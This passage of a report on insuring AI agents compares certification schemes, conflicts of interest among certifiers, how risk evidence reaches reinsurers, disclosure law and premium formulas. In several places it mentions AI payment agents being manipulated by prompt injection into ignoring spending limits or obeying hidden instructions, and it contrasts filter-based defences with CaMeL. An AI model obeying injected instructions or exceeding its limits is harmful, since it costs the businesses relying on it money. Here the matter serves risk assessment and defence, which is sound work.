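Two older documents cover some of the same topics. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to ISO, the Verisk subsidiary that wrote the AI exclusions. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The table is based on a comparison by Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC. The details on auditors come from Zeltser.

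| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation's management of AI risk | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing | Required, with no pass mark | Recommended, with no pass mark | Required every quarter, with set scores |
| Hallucinations | Not mentioned | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Safeguards and outside tests required |
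| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Every quarter |
| Who accredits auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | Nobody, as there is no certificate | AIUC |

Of the three, only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on how an agent behaves. Zeltser and Mindgard make the same distinction between certifying a management process and testing an agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing AI risk and assigning responsibility for it. This is useful evidence about management, but a company could hold the certificate even if its payment agent made 400 mistakes a year.

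The NIST framework may matter more after a loss than before one. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to refer to it, not ISO/IEC 42001, when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A company that can show it followed the framework may therefore be cheaper to defend, even though the framework sets no test for its AI agent.

Insurers would most like to know whether certified agents produce fewer or smaller claims. Trout and colleagues say the industry still has to learn which controls reduce losses, which tests predict best and which deployments lead to claims, and they expect insurers to learn this from the early years of auditing. Three of them work for the company that issues AIUC-1 certificates, so they would have had good reason to present any favourable claims results. For now, insurers have to use judgement to set any discount for a certificate.

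Certified agents can also differ greatly in risk. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that makes trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents for a law firm. Both could hold the same certificate, but a carrier that charged the same price for both would be treating different risks as equal, which certification is meant to prevent.

### A certifier that also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. It also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests their agents, according to Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved as an auditor. AIUC combines these roles deliberately, and Fortune (2025) described its aim at launch as building the insurance, audit and certification that companies need to use AI agents safely.

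Applicants for AIUC-1 choose their own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC's founders reply that inaccurate ratings would harm them too, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that "insurers have an incentive to tell the truth". An insurer that overstates a risk loses customers to cheaper rivals, and one that understates it has to pay the claims. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US motor insurers fund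 to rate cars, keeps its ratings honest because those insurers bear the cost of crashes.

The reply is partly convincing, but AIUC does not appear to pay the claims itself. Mindgard, drawing on media reports, describes it as similar to a managing general agent, backed by a licensed carrier and with Beazley named as one partner. In that role, AIUC would earn commission on premiums, and perhaps a bonus if claims stay low.

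An invented example shows how much weaker that incentive can be. A managing general agent sells $10 million of cover for a 15% commission, or $1.5 million, and gets another $300,000 if claims stay below $6 million. If lenient certificates push claims up to $11 million, the agent loses the $300,000 and the carrier pays the $11 million. If the same leniency brought in an extra $2 million of premium, the commission on it would replace the lost bonus. The carrier would eventually end the contract, which would cost the agent far more, but serious claims can take years to arrive.

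The reply also doesn't apply to every certificate, because insurance is a separate purchase and a company can get certified and then buy cover elsewhere or not at all. If the company's agent then fails, AIUC's reputation suffers but its insurance business loses nothing. A rival carrier that accepts an AIUC-1 certificate is therefore relying on a firm that has no money at stake in that policy.

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with conflicts of interest differently, because independent bodies accredit its certifiers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for these certifiers, who must not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise their impartiality, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditation board, NABCB. The client still pays the certifier, so a conflict remains, but the accreditation body can withdraw the certifier's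 accreditation. Schellman works under both systems. An outside body accredits it for ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC approves it for AIUC-1.

Accreditation is still rare in the wider market. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, few if any of them accredited by the national body. BSI, the British standards organisation, says many assurance providers are also AI developers.

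In Insurance Thought Leadership, Joerg Proeve calls for an independent source of evidence between company and insurer, similar to a credit rating agency between borrower and lender. The history of credit ratings suggests that who pays for the evidence matters. Carriers could fund a testing body together, as motor insurers do. Until one exists, a carrier can ask for the raw test results as well as the certificate, and pay a different tester to repeat a sample of the tests.

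### What fire insurers do with standards

Fire insurers have long used standards to set prices. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary, scores US communities from 0 to 105.5 points on its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which developed from a 1915 schedule. The score reflects how well a community's emergency communications, fire department and water supply meet standards from bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association. Property insurers use the score to set premiums, so buildings in communities with better scores cost less to insure. A parallel schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes.

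Trout and colleagues suggest a similar composite score for AI agents, based on how current the safeguards are, how well the company monitors the agent, how the agent performs under stress and how good the company's governance is. Unlike a certificate, a score can distinguish an agent that barely passes from an excellent one, and it shows the company what to improve. The opaque company could gain points by having the bank enforce its spending cap, and more by passing a test on 3,000 of its own invoices.

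The comparison with fire insurance has limits. Trout and colleagues say the fire discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite a finding that adopting newer building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That finding shows the value of good codes but doesn't directly show that the scores predict claims. Fire insurers can check their scores against a century of fires, but nobody can yet check how many points a payment cap or an attentive reviewer should be worth. A town's water mains also change slowly, while a company may replace its agent's model twice in one policy year, so every score for an AI agent would need a date and a list of changes that cancel it. With so few claims to learn from, a schedule for AI agents would do better to start with three or four broad price bands than with a 105.5-point scale.

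## How evidence passes from the company to brokers, carriers and reinsurers

A dated score can lower the price of cover for an AI agent only if it reaches the people who set that price, most of whom never visit the company. The controlled company's evidence passes through a broker and a carrier, who each shorten it, before it reaches a reinsurer.

### From payment log to reinsurer's spreadsheet

The company holds a trace for each of its 200,000 payments a year, as well as bank settings, change records and the results of its planted-error test. This is far more than anyone will read, so the finance director might pick out 40 pages for the broker.

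The broker turns the company's evidence into a submission, the document that carriers read before they quote. Underwriters have many submissions to read, so the broker may cut the part about the agent to two pages. The broker removes the raw logs first, then the methods behind the numbers. "Reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors" becomes "effective human review". The broker may also be tempted to play down the 31 wrong payments that went out, since a rival applicant may report none.

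The carrier's underwriter reads the submission, asks questions, and files the answers with a price and terms. Some of the most useful answers may come in a call with the head of payments and never get into the file. If a managing general agent does this work, the carrier may receive only a bordereau, a spreadsheet with one row for each policy.

A reinsurer that covers a whole class of policies usually gets a similar spreadsheet, or just totals. A row might show the policyholder's industry, the limit, the premium and the dates, so the controlled payment agent and the opaque one would look identical. The reinsurer also has few past AI claims by which to judge the carrier.

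| Holder | What it has | What it needs | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Traces, settings, test results | A clear view of its own risk | Raw logs, supplier details |
| Broker | A submission of a few pages | Facts that several carriers can use | Methods, sample sizes, awkward results |
| Carrier | Answers, price and terms | Evidence on frequency, severity and proof | Whatever has no column in its policy system |
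| Reinsurer | One row per policy, or totals | A few facts in the same form from every carrier | |

Some of this loss of detail is useful, because a reinsurer covering 3,000 policies could not read 3,000 evidence files. It is worse when evidence comes to sound stronger as it is passed on. The opaque company's $20,000 limit exists only in the agent's written instructions. The company calls it a limit, the broker writes "payments capped at $20,000", and the carrier's clerk enters "spending cap: yes". Nobody has lied, but the reinsurer now credits the company with a control that an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore.

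Careful carriers also lose out when this detail is missing. Suppose one carrier inspects every AI agent and another accepts a ticked checklist. If the reinsurer cannot tell them apart and charges both the same, the first pays for its inspections but gets no discount on its reinsurance. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to make carriers report their AI exposure and apply minimum underwriting controls. This would help only if all carriers reported the same facts in the same way.

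### A record that can travel

Evidence is portable if someone who had no part in producing it can understand it, check it and lawfully use it. A portable record needs seven things:

- A common format, so that "spending cap" means the same thing in every record.
- A stated scope, which names the agent, the task and the tools that the assessor examined.
- The version of the model and of the system around it, including the agent's instructions.
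- A date and an expiry, with a list of changes that cancel the record early.
- A named assessor, and the name of whoever paid for the assessment.
- A way to verify that the record is genuine.
- Permission to reuse it, because a testing firm's contract may let only its client rely on the results.

One way to verify a record is with a digital fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. The assessor keeps the code for the full report, and a carrier that receives the report later can calculate the code again and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has altered the report, but it does not show whether the tests were good.

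The table shows a minimum record for the controlled payment agent and the part of each entry that a reinsurer could use. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry in the full record | What should reach the reinsurer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agent that pays approved supplier invoices | "Supplier payments" |
| Exposure | 200,000 payments a year | The same number |
| Version | Model provider, model, fixed version; instructions last changed 3 September 2026 | Provider and model |
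| Authority | Grade 3: acts alone within limits that other software enforces | Grade 3 |
| Fraud limit | Bank blocks more than $100,000 a day to new or changed accounts | $100,000 a day, enforced by bank |
| Test result | 6 wrong payments in 3,000 invoices drawn at random | Error rate under 0.5% |
| Human review | Payments above $5,000; reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors | Nothing |
| Traces | Complete, and the agent cannot alter them | "Complete" |
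| Incidents | 20 wrong payments stopped; 31 sent, 29 of them recovered | Two unrecovered payments |
| Date and expiry | Tested 12 October 2026; expires 12 January 2027, or when the model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds change | Both dates |
| Assessor | A named testing firm, paid by the company | Name and payer |
| Verification | Fingerprint of the full report; contact at the testing firm | Fingerprint |
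| Permission | Carriers asked to quote, and their reinsurers | Confirmation that it covers the reinsurer |
| Withheld material | Supplier names and fraud rules, both of which the assessor saw | Whether any of it affects the result |

The reinsurer's version keeps 13 of the 14 fields in some form, whereas an ordinary spreadsheet row keeps none. It leaves out human review because those numbers mean little to someone who doesn't know how the company planted the errors. It gives the error rate as a band, which is about as precise as 3,000 trials allow. The opaque company could fill in little besides its exposure, but the reinsurer could at least see from the blanks that the carrier had insured an agent it couldn't assess.

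### What the company has to disclose

UK law already requires companies to pass on some of this evidence. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a "fair presentation" of its risk before it buys a policy. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to accept the risk and on what terms.

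The Act treats the company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, plus whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. A finance director who has never heard of the AI tool in the purchasing department may therefore still breach the duty by leaving it out. Disclosure also has to be reasonably clear and accessible, so the company can't send 200,000 traces and leave the underwriter to find the problem.

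If the business breaches the duty deliberately or recklessly, the carrier can cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium. For an innocent or careless breach, the outcome depends on what the carrier would have done with the right information. If it would have refused the risk altogether, it can reject all claims but has to return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion:

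claim paid = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

Suppose the opaque company tells its carrier, by honest mistake, that the bank enforces the $20,000 cap. The carrier then charges a premium of £20,000 instead of £50,000. If the agent sends £300,000 to a fraudster, the carrier can pay only 20/50 of the loss, £120,000. The Act also applies to reinsurance, so if the carrier repeats the mistake to its reinsurer, the reinsurer could pay the carrier less too.

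US law varies by state, and many states let a carrier rescind the whole policy over a material false answer on an application. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers had sold cyber cover to an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer's chief executive had signed an application stating that the company required multi-factor authentication for remote and administrator access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company used it only on its firewall. Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, and in August both sides agreed that it was void. No court ruled on whether the answer was false, but the manufacturer lost its cover for the attack.

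A company is more likely to make an honest mistake when answering questions about AI agents than when stating whether multi-factor authentication is switched on for a given system. It could answer "yes" to "Does a human approve payments?" even if a clerk spends only six seconds on each one. It would be safer to state, for example, that a person reviews payments above $5,000 and that reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors, which is less impressive than "yes" but much harder for a carrier to call false.

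### Why both sides hold back

Companies are wary of giving insurers internal data because they fear it will be used against them in a claim dispute, according to Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership. They have some reason to expect disputes. In a Gallagher Re survey, reported by the trade site Captive.com in *Gallagher Re* (2026), one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Insurance fully covered only just over half of those losses, though the article doesn't give the reasons for the shortfalls. But withholding facts that existed before the policy began is usually riskier than disclosing them. If the company discloses the 31 wrong payments, it may pay more for its cover, but the carrier can't later refuse a claim on the grounds that the company hid them.

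Legal privilege lets a company withhold its communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, from an opponent in court. The company may lose that protection if it sends such a document to a broker and five carriers. Even a report it never shares may not be protected. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers suing over a data breach the security firm Mandiant's report on it, partly because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report without a lawsuit.

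Fear of lawsuits also affects insurers, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped policyholders hide damaging information. A company can reduce the conflict between sharing evidence and limiting its legal exposure by commissioning a factual test report to share and a separate analysis of who might be liable, which its lawyers write and keep.

Insurers have their own reason to prefer not to know about a client's weaknesses. Proeve says he learned at a cyber managing general agent that an insurer may face a negligence claim if it scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it. He thinks AI makes this problem worse because weaknesses are harder to define and there is no patch to install.

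The UK Act gives insurers a further reason not to test a company's AI systems, because it treats a carrier as knowing information that it holds and that is readily available to its underwriter. A carrier whose own test showed that the payment agent obeys hidden instructions could not reject a claim on the ground that the company never mentioned this, while a carrier that never ran the test still could. The contract could weaken this incentive by stating what happens to findings. For example, it might require the carrier to report each weakness to the company within five days, and the company to fix it within 30 days of the report. The contract could also state that the carrier doesn't promise to find every weakness.

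Trade secrets are the remaining obstacle, and keeping some details of the payment agent secret also helps prevent fraud. A criminal who learned that payments below $5,000 skip human review would send invoices for $4,900. The obvious solution is for the company to show everything to an outside assessor, who passes on only the conclusions.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this approach in autumn 2026 to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was not working for insurers. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list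 quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

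METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also published a table naming the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, but readers could not check how METR got from that evidence to its conclusion. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

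The case also shows how a fact can change as it passes between documents. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said the speed-up AI gave its research was significant but less than twofold. METR read a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). As Brinsa describes it, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. "Less than two" may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. A broker who writes "effective human review" changes the evidence in a similar way.

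An insurer is in a stronger position than METR's readers because it doesn't compete with the company, can sign a confidentiality agreement, and can decline to quote if it sees too little. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar distinction, explaining that Anthropic gives evaluators deep access to information it cannot publish. A carrier could likewise read the full file on a payment agent, but the reinsurer, which receives only the summary, would be in roughly the same position as METR's readers.

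However, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write and reveals no secrets, but lets a reader judge how far to trust a summary. This is why the payment agent's record has a field for withheld material.

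### Forms, licensed verifiers and provider data

A standard application form would be the cheapest improvement. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues called on ACORD, the nonprofit that maintains many of the insurance industry's standard forms, and the Lloyd's Market Association to produce model AI questionnaires. Neither appears to have issued one by early December. Insurers in the Gallagher Re survey expect to update their renewal questionnaires, so without a standard, brokers may soon face different AI questions from each carrier.

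Some in the industry would rather exchange data directly than use forms. In *AI is speeding up insurance's paperwork* (Sellers, 2026), the executive Mark Bennett argues that the bigger gain will come when brokers, wholesalers and carriers do this. Direct exchange would avoid the retyping that turned a written instruction into "spending cap: yes", but the firms would first have to agree what each field means, and drafting a shared form is a good way to do that. An answer sent by form or data feed can still be false even when the question is clear, as Travelers' question about multi-factor authentication was.

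CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organisations to check the answers. These organisations would test AI systems against measurable standards, and their findings would carry legal weight. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS paper. Connecticut has passed a law that allows up to five licensed verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027 and defines the weight that verification will carry as evidence in civil lawsuits. Ohio's bill, still in committee in early August 2026, would go further. A company whose system had passed would be presumed not liable for harm in the verified category, unless clear and convincing evidence showed that it had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden risks found later.

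These legal benefits apply when someone else sues the company. They would help if the payment agent leaked a supplier's bank details, but not if it sent the company's own money to a fraudster. For such first-party losses, the saving on the premium has to cover the cost of verification. A draft federal bill would require regular verification, but only for large AI developers, not for companies that just use an agent.

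Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Her objection is weaker for a payment agent, because a verifier can test a claim such as "the bank rejects any payment above $20,000" in an afternoon.

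The firms that supply AI models and cloud computing could also send evidence straight to the carrier. Trout and colleagues list what these firms can see, including which model version a customer runs, whether its content filter is on, which tools its agent calls and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. The company does not report this evidence itself, so it can't give a wrong answer. The evidence would also be cheap enough to use for policies too small to justify the cost of an inspection.

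A model provider sees only part of the deployment. It might record that an agent called a payment tool 800 times in a day, but not whether the invoices were genuine or whether the bank would have blocked a larger sum. It also sells the model, so it has a reason not to volunteer data that make the model look unreliable. Provider data could show which model version was used and help check the exposure, but someone else would have to test the controls.

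### A rating body and the lesson of credit ratings

Under Proeve's proposal, the company would show its secrets to an independent rating body, and the carrier would see only the rating. This could ease both the company's fear of disclosure and the insurer's fear of knowing too much. But the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's objection to licensed verifiers applies equally here. He argues that if AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they will shop around for a lenient one, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

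CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. It adds that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and Congress gave it powers to supervise them in 2006. Official recognition arguably made the problem worse, because financial rules rewarded high ratings, so issuers wanted them whether or not investors trusted them. Ohio's legal presumption could have the same effect, because a company would want to pass verification for the protection in court, even if no carrier gave the result much weight.

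A ban on shareholdings also leaves the fee in place. Suppose each of Connecticut's five possible verifiers has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe agent, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can take an unsafe agent to all five and show carriers only the best result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one pass. The chance would be lower if the verifiers used similar tests and made the same mistakes. A public register of every assessment a company starts, including those it abandons, would remove most of the benefit of shopping around.

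CSIS adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would keep checking because its own money is at stake. But investors bought overrated mortgage securities even though their own money was at stake. Bond ratings are also easier to check, because defaults are usually public and anyone can compare them with past ratings. Losses from internal AI mostly stay private, so a lenient rating body could go unnoticed for years unless carriers gave it their claims data.

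The claims data would also show whether the ratings predict losses. Proeve wants a proven link from a measurable signal to the frequency of losses, and from there to their cost, but he has seen no public demonstration of one. Firms such as Holistic AI and Credo AI already score AI systems for bias and robustness, but he notes that their scores were designed for compliance teams and don't show how likely or costly a loss is.

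Changing who pays for assessments would help make assessors more independent. METR accepts no fee for its assessments and relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, so an unpaid assessor still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. A rating body would have more leverage if carriers refused to quote without a rating.

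Carriers could pay for the ratings themselves, but each would be tempted to use ratings that its rivals had bought. Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors and began to charge issuers around 1970. The economist Lawrence White suggests that one reason was the photocopier, which let investors share ratings without paying. A levy on every AI policy would avoid this free-riding, and the rating body could assign assessors at random so that no company picked its own. At $10,000 each, 100 assessments a year would cost $1 million, and raising that through a 2% levy would take $50 million of premium. Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover today as "immaterial", so for now a carrier that wants an assessor the applicant didn't choose will probably have to hire one itself.

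## Calculating a premium with little loss history

After inspecting a payment agent, an insurer still has to set a premium. For most kinds of insurance, actuaries start from past claims on similar risks and adjust for the applicant's differences. AI agents have few recorded claims so far, and most of the public cases involve losses unlike those a payment agent would cause.

### Lawsuits, incidents and usage

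Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, keeps one of the larger counts of AI lawsuits. It worked with Gallagher Re and MIT on *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the report counts more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. About 12% of the cases concern patents, 11% copyright, and 10% breaches of privacy or misused personal data, which the report classes as personal injury. None of these categories would include a company's loss from an AI agent paying the wrong supplier.

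In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published a study of 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Misinformation and deepfakes made up 599 of the incidents (84%). Intellectual property or the way developers trained their models was the subject of 150 of the lawsuits (60%) (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Companies that only use AI "barely register" in the data (Sellers 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). An insurer could use the data to learn how often people sue AI developers, but not how often an AI agent that processes invoices loses money.

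Counts of AI lawsuits also differ between sources. Trout and colleagues searched George Washington University's database of AI litigation for cases about generative AI and agents and found 217, less than a third of Testudo's total. To calculate a loss rate from either count, an insurer would also need the number of companies or tasks that could have led to a lawsuit.

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they built one index of incidents and another of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: press-reported incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models.

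By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents had grown by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two series.

An actuary could do little with this result. The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked and with unproven allegations. Most of the usage is by consumers, and three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses. If chatbots answer billions more harmless questions while a few thousand agents begin to move money, incidents per use could fall even as the cost of claims rises. Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing faster than incidents.

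### Why internal losses stay out of the data

An incident usually enters a public database because a journalist writes about it or someone submits a report. If a company's AI payment agent sends $18,000 to a fraudster, the finance department will probably learn of it first and has no reason to tell anyone else. Nobody sues either, because the company has lost its own money. When an outsider suffers a loss, the two sides may settle out of court or take years to reach a judgment.

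Some companies don't notice when an AI system causes a loss. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents often fail silently, meaning that the software keeps running but produces results that look plausible and are wrong. For example, if an agent pays an invoice twice, the payment system shows two ordinary entries.

Insurers have private claims records, but these are hard to search for AI losses. Allianz Commercial, a large insurer, says most carriers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims and that AI losses often end up under cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost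 certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the size of the unidentified losses cannot be calculated from the confirmed ones.

Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Trout and colleagues estimate more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. Rosanes adds that some people in the industry think the study's warnings are overstated, since AIUC gains if specialist AI cover grows.

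Even well-documented incident reports seldom say how much money was lost. Trout and colleagues know of few if any public databases that record exact dollar costs. They want insurers to pool their records, as major cyber insurers began to do in 2021 through the CyberAcuView partnership. Each entry would include the model, whether the system was internal or external, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. Insurers may find AI data easier to share than cyber data, because an agent's error rate reveals no personal information and does not help an attacker much.

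### The formula, term by term

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for pricing an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a loss. Where AI claims are scarce, one proposal is to estimate it from similar losses that did not involve AI. A $15,000 payment to the wrong account costs the same whether a clerk or an AI agent sent it, and a leaked customer file leads to much the same lawsuits. An insurer can therefore know a lot about severity before the first AI claim. Red teaming can add an estimate of the worst case.

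Probability is the chance of a loss per unit of activity, here per payment. It is harder to borrow from data on clerks, because agents and clerks make different mistakes. Trout and colleagues would estimate it from test results until claims data are good enough. But not every error found in a test would lead to a loss. The controlled company sent 31 wrong payments in a year and recovered 29, so the probability that matters for the price is two in 200,000.

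Exposure is the number of payments. Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected loss, and the remaining terms adjust it.

System specification covers features of the agent that affect its risk but are hard to measure directly. Trout and colleagues compare it to wildfire insurance, where underwriters look at the slope of the land, the prevailing wind and how close the brush is to the house. For an AI agent, one such feature is its defence against prompt injection. Some defences only try to recognise suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, keep the documents an agent reads separate from the instructions that control its actions, so certain attacks cannot work. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge lower premiums for agents with the second kind of defence.

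The sector term reflects the industry where the agent is used, because the same mistake can lead regulators to intervene at a bank but only cause a stock shortage at a shop. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

The last step divides by one minus the margin because carriers usually set expenses and profit as a share of the premium. If that share is 30%, a carrier that needs $50,000 for claims must charge $50,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $71,400. Adding 30% to $50,000 gives a premium of $65,000, which leaves only $45,500 for claims after the carrier takes its 30%. The published formula mentions only profit, but the premium also has to cover commissions, inspections and claims handling.

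### Two invented premiums

The table applies the formula to the two payment agents. All the numbers are invented. The system specification and sector terms are both 1, so they make no adjustment. None is needed because the loss rates and costs already describe these particular agents.

| | Controlled agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss rate | 1 per 100,000 | 1 per 50,000 |
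| Losses a year | 2 | 4 |
| Average cost of a loss | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| With an accumulation factor of 1.25 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Premium, with 30% for expenses and profit | About $71,000 | About $429,000 |

The opaque company pays six times as much because the carrier assumes it will have twice as many losses, each costing three times as much. The carrier has some evidence for its assumptions about the controlled company, which lost two payments last year. That company's bank also blocks any payment above $20,000, so no single payment can lose more than that. The assumptions about the opaque company are little more than an underwriter's judgement, because nobody has counted its losses and its $20,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

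A gap of about $357,000 gives the opaque company a strong reason to change. If clerks earning $30 an hour spent two and a half minutes checking each payment, checking all 200,000 would take about 8,300 hours a year and cost $250,000. Asking the bank to enforce the limit would cost far less.

### How much weight a short record deserves

Setting the premium at $71,000 means taking the controlled company's record at face value, which is generous after only one year. An agent that loses four payments a year on average would still lose two or fewer in about one year out of four, so the carrier can't tell whether the record reflects a good agent or luck.

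Actuaries deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends the policyholder's own record with a prior estimate, the rate they would have expected without that record:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Z is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of experience. A common version sets Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of payments in the record and k is the number of payments that the prior estimate is worth. The value of k should be smaller when similar companies differ more, because the group's rate is then a less reliable guide to any one of them.

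Suppose the carrier's prior for payment agents is one loss per 50,000 payments, and it weights that prior as if it came from 600,000 payments. After one year, the controlled company has recorded 200,000 payments, so Z is 25%. Its own rate is 1 loss per 100,000 payments and the prior is 2, so the blended rate is 1.75 per 100,000. This raises the expected loss to $70,000 and the premium to $125,000. After three such years, Z would be 50% and the premium about $107,000. The opaque company has no usable record, so Z is zero and the carrier prices its cover at the prior rate of one loss per 50,000 payments, the rate in the table.

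The usual calculation assumes that old experience stays relevant, but companies keep changing their agents. If each year's payments lose half their weight every year, the record can never count for more than 400,000 payments. Z then stops at 40%, and the premium never falls below about $114,000 on this evidence. It could get closer to $71,000 only if the company kept the agent stable or the carrier pooled records from many similar agents.

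Pooling loss records helps a great deal, but it requires many companies. One traditional standard gives a loss record full weight after 1,082 claims, enough for the observed claim frequency to fall within 5% of the true frequency nine times out of ten. A single company with two losses a year would need 541 years to reach that number. An insurer covering 541 such companies could reach it in one year if their AI agents were alike and their losses independent.

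An insurer also needs a source for its prior. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring an AI insurance company before dropping the idea, proposed in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum to use human professionals as the baseline. To insure AI systems that do legal work, they would have experts count the potentially costly mistakes in documents by lawyers and in comparable documents by the AI system. They would then multiply the AI system's mistake rate by a "fudge factor", because reviewers have more practice at spotting human errors and because some failures would be unforeseen. If the adjusted rate was still lower than the lawyers', the premium would be the same as for the lawyers. If it was higher, the insurer would charge much more or refuse cover.

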